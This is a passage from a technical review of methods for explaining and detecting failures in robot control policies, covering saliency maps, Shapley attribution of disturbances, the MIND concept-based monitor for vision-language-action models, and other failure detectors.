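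A patch that has no effect still gets a positive score, because other patches are blurred along with it and the action changes anyway. Its exact score depends on how often the random masks happened to blur it, which matters when watching a map over time. Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks and a setting of 0.3, which they define in their algorithm as the probability of keeping a patch but call the mask ratio in their results. If each mask blurs 30% of the patches, a given patch is blurred about 30 times, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so irrelevant patches differ in brightness by around 15% by chance. If each mask blurs 70%, they differ by about 7%.

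The algorithm draws the masks once and reuses them at every time step. An irrelevant patch that was blurred unusually often can therefore stay slightly bright throughout the run, and a viewer could mistake this for a persistent influence. Dividing by the number of times each patch was blurred would remove most of the problem. Zhang and colleagues avoided this because it can introduce a small bias, but with 100 masks the bias should matter less than the noise.

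Their main check was to alter the nuisance areas and see whether larger changes in the map went with larger changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. This favours their method, though the test gives their score an advantage because both are based on changes in the action.

Computing one map takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single action. In these experiments π0.5 chose a new sequence of movements 2.5 times per second, so explaining every decision in a ten-second run would take a little over two minutes. That is too slow for monitoring a moving robot but practical after the run. The algorithm can also compute maps only every few steps and interpolate the rest. Interpolation is risky near the onset of a failure because it makes a sudden change look gradual.

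### Finding the time steps that mattered

All these maps divide credit among the inputs at one time step. Another approach scores the time steps themselves.

EDGE, the reward-predicting model mentioned earlier, learns from recorded episodes, and the weights in its prediction indicate which steps were important. It needs no access to the policy's network, but a step can help predict the outcome without having caused it. An empty gripper at step 45 predicts failure almost perfectly, while the turn at step 25 predicts it less well because the arm sometimes recovers. A method that ranks steps by how well they predict failure may therefore place step 45 above step 25, where the failure began.

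StateMask, a 2023 method, instead finds the critical steps in a run by intervening in the agent's actions. It trains a second network to choose, at each step, whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. Training gives this network a bonus for every replacement but requires the agent's total reward to stay about the same. The network therefore learns to replace actions that make little difference, and the steps it leaves unchanged are the critical ones.

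This comes closer to measuring cause and effect, but a critical step isn't necessarily a mistake. A random movement while the gripper closes on the bowl would ruin most attempts, so that step is critical even if the policy always handles it well. In a run already lost by step 26, a random action at step 40 changes nothing. To find a mistake, one can replace the policy's action at a suspected step with a specific alternative, such as going straight instead of left, and measure whether the chance of success rises.

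### Noise in a failed cart-pole run

Some failures begin outside the policy, with a gust of wind or a bad sensor reading. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on testing autonomous systems, covers methods for finding such failures. A JuliaCon (2025) talk presents a case study based on the book, in which two aircraft are on a collision course. A series of observation errors can mislead the controller that is supposed to keep them apart, even if no single error is large enough to cause the collision.

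Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes this as a disturbance trajectory, $X = [x_1, \ldots, x_N]$, with one disturbance per step. It distinguishes finding any sequence that causes a failure from finding the most likely one. The most likely sequence is usually more useful for explaining failures, because almost any controller fails if the wind is strong enough.

A Stanford lecture, summarised in Summify's *Stanford AA228V I Validation of Safety Critical Systems I Explainability*, examines which disturbances caused a failure. Its example is the cart-pole, a cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. The policy learned from demonstrations, and random noise made the pole fall during a 40-step run.

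The simplest test is to remove the noise at one step and rerun the simulation. As with redundant sensors, this test can miss shared responsibility. Suppose a hard push at step 12 tilts the pole, and then either of two small pushes, at steps 20 and 21, would bring it down. Shapley values can divide the credit if we let $v(C)$ be 1 when the pole falls with only the noise in $C$ present, and 0 when it stays up.

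| Push | Removing only this push | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Step 12 | Pole stays up | 2/3 |
| Step 20 | Pole still falls | 1/6 |
| Step 21 | Pole still falls | 1/6 |

The push at step 20 makes the difference in only one of the six orderings (12, 20, 21), so its score is 1/6. The push at step 21 also scores 1/6, because it makes the difference only in the ordering 12, 21, 20. The push at step 12 makes the difference in the other four orderings, so its score is 4/6.

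Shapley values work better here than for camera images, because a missing disturbance has a natural meaning. Setting the noise to zero gives a run that could happen.

The difficulty is the number of orderings. With 40 steps, any of 40 disturbances can come first, any of the remaining 39 second, and so on, which gives

$$40! = 40 \times 39 \times \cdots \times 1 \approx 8.2 \times 10^{47}.$$

An exact calculation needs one simulation for each subset of the disturbances, or $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) in total. That is fewer than the lecture summary's count of operations, but it would still take about 35 years at 1,000 simulations per second.

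Sampling makes the problem manageable. The procedure starts with no noise, adds the disturbances one by one in a random order, and records which addition changes the outcome. It then repeats this with new orderings and averages the results. One ordering takes 41 simulations. All orderings share the first simulation, which has no noise, and the last, which has all of it, so 100 orderings take at most 3,902.

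The accuracy depends on how many orderings are sampled, not on how many exist (40 factorial). For a disturbance whose true score is 0.25, and which only ever pushes the outcome towards failure, 100 orderings give a standard error of about 0.04, and four times as many halve it. This is accurate enough to identify one or two decisive pushes but not to rank all 40 disturbances, because their scores add up to 1 and most must be very small.

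The scores also treat the policy as fixed. In the lecture's example, the demonstrations had covered only the central part of the state space, and the policy behaved unpredictably when noise pushed the system outside it. So even when the hard push is the most important disturbance, the best remedy can be to collect demonstrations of recovering from hard pushes. A plot of the policy's action in every state revealed the weak regions. Such plots are practical for a cart-pole, which has few state features, but not for a robot with a camera.

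When the noise affects a sensor, the two kinds of attribution can complement each other. Shapley values over time might pick out the aircraft's altitude reading at step 12, and a heatmap for that step could then show whether the controller's command depended on altitude.

### Can single-step scores explain a whole run?

Baier and colleagues object that feature attribution explains a single action without connecting it to the long-term objective. They suggest that explanations of sequential decisions may need other units, such as trajectories and key events. A recent experiment on language-model agents seems to support them. These agents carry out tasks by calling software tools over many steps, so their failures also develop over time.

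*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho et al., 2026) examines 50 runs in which an agent based on o4-mini handled airline customer requests, and 33 in which an agent based on GPT-4.1 looked up information on the web. GPT-5 read a log of each run, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and checked for six kinds of problem. These included poor tool choice and inconsistent state tracking, such as losing track of which flight a customer had booked.

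State tracking stood out in the airline tasks, where the judge flagged it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, 49% less often than runs without it (73.5%). Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that reading logs localises failures, while attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose them.

The samples are small. The percentages match 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper states that there were 22 failures and 28 successes. An exact test on the counts that match the percentages gives $p \approx 0.03$, before any correction for testing six kinds of problem. In the web tasks, only two runs succeeded. The judge flagged poor tool choice in 48% of the failures and in neither success, but at that rate two runs would both go unflagged about 27% of the time.

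More importantly, the experiment did not test attribution on the steps of a run. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to the regression. The flags describe whole runs, so no method could have recovered a time step from them. SHAP did give high scores to state tracking, in agreement with the logs. But the study does not compare the judge's findings with known failure onsets, so it does not measure how well the logs locate failures.

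The paper's discussion is more moderate than its conclusion. According to the discussion, step-by-step attribution can be informative if researchers also record which actions were available and what the agent knew, and have a way to combine the steps into an account of the run. The paper also distinguishes slow failures, in which small inconsistencies build up, from fast ones, in which a single wrong choice ends the attempt. A heatmap at the onset is more likely to explain a fast failure, because a slow one may have no single step worth explaining.

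Attribution can cover earlier steps when the input includes them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) starts with one action by a language agent, the history before it and an auditor's question. It aims to recover the relevant parts of the history and the steps that connect them to the action. If the agent cancelled the wrong flight, for example, the trace could show that it misread a booking number ten steps earlier.

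This is possible because a language agent usually receives its history as text. A robot policy that sees only the current image has no such record, so the bad turn at step 25 influences the closing at step 40 only through the position of the arm. Tracing that influence requires a simulator or another attempt with the real robot.

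## Naming the concepts behind a failure

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, a heatmap cannot show whether the policy misestimated the bowl's position or chose to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues built MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis) to distinguish these causes using the policy's internal activity. If a dictionary feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is inactive, MIND attributes the failure to the choice to close too early.

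They tested it on OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA. All three are vision-language-action models, so the results may not carry over to agents trained from reward alone.

### How features get their names

MIND applies its sparse autoencoder to every token separately. A token is one patch of the camera image, one word of the instruction or one part of the coming action. OpenVLA's dictionary has 16,384 features, and typically 40 to 50 of them are active at each token.

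A fixed rule then picks names from a list of concepts that the researchers wrote beforehand. The simulator records when each concept is true, and the rule compares this with the moments at which a feature fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings while the concept is true}}{\text{all firings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{firings while the concept is true}}{\text{all moments when the concept is true}}.$$

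Suppose a feature fires 100 times, and the gripper closes next 94 of those times. If the gripper closes next at 400 moments in total, the precision is 0.94 and the recall is 0.235. A concept can name a feature only if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The name then has to meet the same thresholds on held-out runs, which for OpenVLA included new starting positions and a task new to MIND.

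In each of OpenVLA's three sets of tasks, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at new starting positions. No individual neurons did, nor did any features from a dictionary fitted to an untrained copy of the policy.

Because the recall threshold is low, a feature can keep its name even if it is inactive 95% of the time that its concept is true. The feature's inactivity is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, although its activity is good evidence that the concept is present. MIND nevertheless reports that the policy did not represent a concept if none of that concept's features activated. On the physical robot, a linear classifier could decode every concept from the activations almost perfectly, including concepts that no dictionary feature was named after.

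### Clamping the named features

Precision and recall show only that a feature accompanies a movement. To test whether the feature can produce it, Ahmed and colleagues ran the policy in simulation with features clamped at 1.5 times their highest recorded value. The table shows some of the results.

| Clamped feature | Movement measured | Share of steps, no clamp | Share, feature clamped | Share, other features clamped |
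|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "up" (Object tasks) | Up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| OpenVLA, "−y" (Spatial tasks) | −y | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| OpenVLA, "down" (Object tasks) | Down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| π0.5, "+x" | +x | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| π0.5, "−x" (low precision) | +x | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

In OpenVLA, clamping a single feature produced the intended arm movement for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For these 12, the arm moved as intended in at most 25% of steps without the clamp and at least 92% with it. The other two concepts were both downward movements, and they worked when the researchers pushed along all the "down" features together.

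This is strong evidence that those features can steer the arm. It is a little narrower than "12 of 14" suggests, because the 14 are seven different movements, most of them counted in more than one set of tasks. Clamping a feature above its normal range also doesn't show how much the policy relies on it in ordinary use. The list does not include closing the gripper, the decision the bowl diagnosis depends on.

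In π0.5, the feature named "+x" predicted movement along +x with high precision, but clamping it drove the arm the other way. Most of the features that did push the arm along +x were labeled "−x", with a precision of 0.37 or less. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the inversion comes from how π0.5 encodes decisions, since directions found by supervised classifiers had the same problem. Their claim that the name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts is generous, because the name implies the wrong direction.

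The inversion may occur because π0.5 refines its action over several passes and feeds the unfinished action back into the network. A feature that tracks the unfinished action would predict the final one very well, but raising the feature would make the action appear to have gone too far along +x, and the next pass would correct it toward −x. On the physical robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in this part of the network at the last pass does come from a copy of the action. Nobody has tested whether this causes the inversion.

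### Are most features memorised after all?

Swann and colleagues found that most dictionary features are memorised. Ahmed and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the result depends on how one builds the dictionary and names its features. They object that the earlier study averaged all the tokens in a frame, and that a person named the features without testing the names on other episodes. The second objection is slightly unfair, because Swann and colleagues labelled a feature general only if its pattern recurred in held-out episodes, although they judged this by eye.

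MIND's counts do not contradict the finding. At most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features (0.36%) kept a name at new starting positions, while the earlier study classed 0.45% as general. The two figures measure different things, because MIND cannot name even a general feature if its meaning is missing from the list. MIND named many more features in π0.5, 4,425 for 31 concepts, but the held-out runs were new layouts of the same four tasks, so a feature tied to one scene could pass that test.

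MIND does show that a dictionary can contain enough reusable features to build a monitor, even if most of its other features are narrow. Applying MIND's naming rule to a dictionary fitted on averaged tokens would test whether averaging caused the earlier result, but the paper's ablations don't include that comparison.

### Splitting a failure score

For every named feature, the monitor tracks whether it is on, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a score:

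$$s_t = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_{t,j}.$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is one of the tracked numbers at step $t$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Because the score is a weighted sum, its distance from the score of an average successful frame splits exactly:

$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar z_j).$$

The bars mark averages over successful frames. With invented numbers for the bowl task, using the share of the last 16 frames in which a feature was on, the split could look like this:

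| Concept | Average in successful frames | Now | Deviation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Bowl grasped | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.9 |

Together the two concepts raise the score by 1.7. A logistic regression's score is the logarithm of the odds, so the estimated odds of failure are about 5.5 times as high as for an average successful frame. "Bowl grasped" raises the score because both its weight and its deviation are negative. MIND adds up the contributions of all features with the same name and ranks the concepts.

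The split is exact, but it can mislead in two ways. First, the baseline averages over whole runs. At step 10 of a successful run, the arm has not grasped the bowl either, so "bowl grasped" contributes the same 0.9. Comparing each step with successful runs at the same stage would remove this effect. Second, concepts can overlap. If "bowl lifted" were on in exactly the same frames as "bowl grasped", the regression could move the weight of −1.5 from one to the other, which would change the explanation without changing any score. In practice, the rankings were fairly stable. When the researchers refitted OpenVLA's monitor on resampled data 20 times, the top concept of an alarm stayed in the top three in a median of 90 to 95% of the refits.

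A real alarm is also harder to interpret than the example. In one failed OpenVLA run, 30% of the evidence came from the decision to close the gripper and 13% from a forward movement. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here. Their inactivity signals that something is unusual but corresponds to no concept.

### How well MIND detects failures

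The usual measure for such a monitor is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares MIND with a monitor that reads the full activation, and gives the share of successful runs with a false alarm in brackets.

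| Policy and task | MIND | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
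| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

The monitor loses almost no accuracy when restricted to named features, which is a useful result, but the restriction does not clearly improve accuracy. The difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is well within the margin of error, and the false-alarm rates of 3% and 6% correspond to three and five of the 88 successful runs.

The 0.991 score came from a tree-based monitor, not the logistic regression, so the exact split does not apply to it.

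On the real robot, detection was weak, and the margins of error for the monitors in the table include chance-level performance. Ahmed and colleagues also report versions that performed better, with an AUROC of 0.84 for the stove and 0.70 for the cups. They chose these after the fact from several prespecified monitors, so the figures are probably optimistic. The stove version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts.

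They blame the recordings, because the operator stopped a failing robot after about two seconds. Only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% for OpenVLA. The small number of attempts doesn't seem to be the main problem, because OpenVLA's monitor still reached 0.86 to 1.00 when they cut its training data to the same size. Cutting OpenVLA's failures to two seconds would test their explanation. If they are right, part of the high accuracy in simulation comes from long recordings of runs that had already failed.

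MIND's definition of failure onset supports the same conclusion. MIND sets the onset at the last time the robot drops the object or, if earlier, the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches. In the earlier example, the arm's chance of success collapsed after a bad turn at step 25. If 90% of successful runs hold the bowl by step 48 and this run never does, MIND would place the onset at step 48. Its training leaves out the frames of failed runs before the onset, so the monitor mostly learns what a failure looks like after it has happened.

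In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained their detector on the frames before the failure. On unseen tasks, it beat the strongest learned alternative by up to 30% on a measure of early detection.

### Detectors that give one score

Most failure detectors for vision-language-action models return a single number. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) passes activations from the policy's last layer through a small network trained on successful and failed runs. The training runs must be labeled by whether they failed, but not by when. On simulated tasks excluded from training, the better version of the detector had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

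The detector sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs to limit the share of future successful runs that trigger a false alarm. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble past ones, which may not be true on a new task. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested unseen tasks, their own method's limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with 0 to 21% for the other detectors they tested.

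Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed runs by combining two warning signs. One is how far the last layer's activation $f$ lies from the training data, measured by the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations in training. The other is whether the policy keeps changing its plan. Suppose the previous plan put the hand at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 8 and 6. The plans differ by 4 centimetres on average. Dividing by the 4 centimetres that the new plan covers gives a score of 1, and the detector then averages such scores over time, because an occasional change of plan is normal.

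The detector raises an alarm if either the plan score or the distance is too high. Which of the two is high gives a rough hint about the problem. Jerky movements tend to raise the plan score, whereas repeating the same failed attempt tends to raise the distance. But the detector can miss a robot that moves smoothly while ignoring its instruction, since its plans and activations may both look normal.

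*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that is easier to interpret. It uses linear regression on π0.5's activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and an alarm means that the robot is behind schedule. The engineer learns that the attempt has stalled, but not why.

### Naming the wrong failure

MIND also has a language model turn the concept record into a short diagnosis. The model receives the times when each concept was on, the top contributors to the alarm and what a successful run would show by then. It must not mention any other concept.

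The diagnoses were often wrong about the type of failure. They matched the simulator in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5's. On the real robot, they were right about 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could score. For the cups, they were right about 4 of 10, and they described at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts as normal.

The record was a bigger problem than the language model because it lacked the concepts needed to tell some failures apart. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers agreed with the record, and a mechanical rule that read the same record did no better, with 16 of 48 correct. On the stove, features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the hand never grasped it, so the diagnosis confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to place it.

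Some failures are hard to classify even by the policy's outward behaviour. *PACE-Bench* (2026) labels failed runs of three vision-language-action models by the missing stage, such as contact or grasp. Between 14.5% and 25.7% of the failures fitted no category, and the benchmark presents its labels as descriptions of behaviour, not as a complete list of causes.

Podolinsky and colleagues instead train a network on annotated examples to predict which of ten failure types occurred. On unseen tasks, the correct type was among the network's top three guesses up to 44% more often than among those of a simple rule based on the most common types. These predictions could help a robot choose a response, but they predict how a person would label the failure and do not describe what the policy represented.

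### Why a contribution is not a cause

A monitor can detect failures almost perfectly and still explain them badly, because anything that reliably accompanies failure helps detect it, even if it isn't the cause. In the worked example, "bowl grasped" made the largest contribution, but the missing grasp is the failure itself rather than its cause, which may have been the bad turn at step 25.

"Gripper closing next" may also be a consequence of the failure, though it looks more like a cause. In the failed OpenVLA run described above, the alarm came 32 steps after the onset, and according to the diagnosis, the policy "decided to close the gripper five times". Some of those decisions may have been retries after the first attempt missed.

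To test the diagnosis, one could restore the state before the gripper first closed, hold the "closing next" feature at zero until the gripper reaches the bowl, and rerun the policy. If the success rate rises, and suppressing other features has no such effect, early closing is a good explanation. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features only to check whether their names were right, and did not use clamping to test why a run failed.

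Factory and aircraft engineers have had the same problem with simpler monitors. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes the contribution plot, which splits an alarm score into one term per sensor and identifies the sensor with the largest term as faulty. But healthy sensors can also get large terms, an effect engineers call smearing. In an example from *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020), the plot correctly identified three faulty variables but also gave noticeable contributions to three others.

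*Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) measured the gap between detecting a failure and diagnosing it in a simulated task with known causes. One robot arm turns a key while another pushes the door. Scripted controllers, not learned policies, made the movements and introduced the faults. The push hand's force sensor could not distinguish a late key hand from a push that was too weak. A repair based on that sensor would push harder even when the fault was a late key hand.

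In 119 attempts, the timing was wrong and the push was also too weak. Correcting only the timing opened the door in 3 attempts, only pushing harder opened it in none, and doing both opened it in 81. When the key hand was late, no passive sensor could detect the weak push, because the force the door needed was hidden until the hands acted together. Bonin and colleagues therefore tried the most likely correction first, then both corrections together. This repaired 297 of 386 failures within two attempts, compared with 211 for a diagnosis that always named a single cause.

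### Drawing the positions an agent predicts

A finer-grained concept, such as the bowl's estimated position, could show more directly than an on-off feature whether the robot misjudged where the bowl was or closed its gripper too early. *CGGT* (Concept-Guided Grounded Training) applies this idea to robot arms trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Besides maximising reward, the network learns to mark the relevant objects in the image and to predict the coordinates of the gripper and those objects.

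After a failed grasp, an engineer can draw the predicted coordinates over the camera image. In the published examples, the gripper closed too far above or below a cube, and some predicted positions were visibly wrong. Across eleven tasks, larger prediction errors were associated with lower returns (average correlation −0.613).

That correlation doesn't show that wrong positions caused the failures. The test scenes changed colours, lighting and textures, which could make the positions harder to predict and separately disrupt the policy's movements. The actions also don't depend on the predicted coordinates. Separate parts of the network compute the coordinates and the action from the same internal features, so the drawn position can be wrong even when the arm is aiming correctly.

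Training on coordinates helped the policy. Without it, the average return in the hardest scenes fell from 203 to 140. But an engineer cannot correct a predicted position and see whether the grasp then succeeds, as a concept bottleneck would allow. A version that forced the internal features to match the coordinates had a return of only 159 in the training scenes, compared with 310 for the version the researchers kept.
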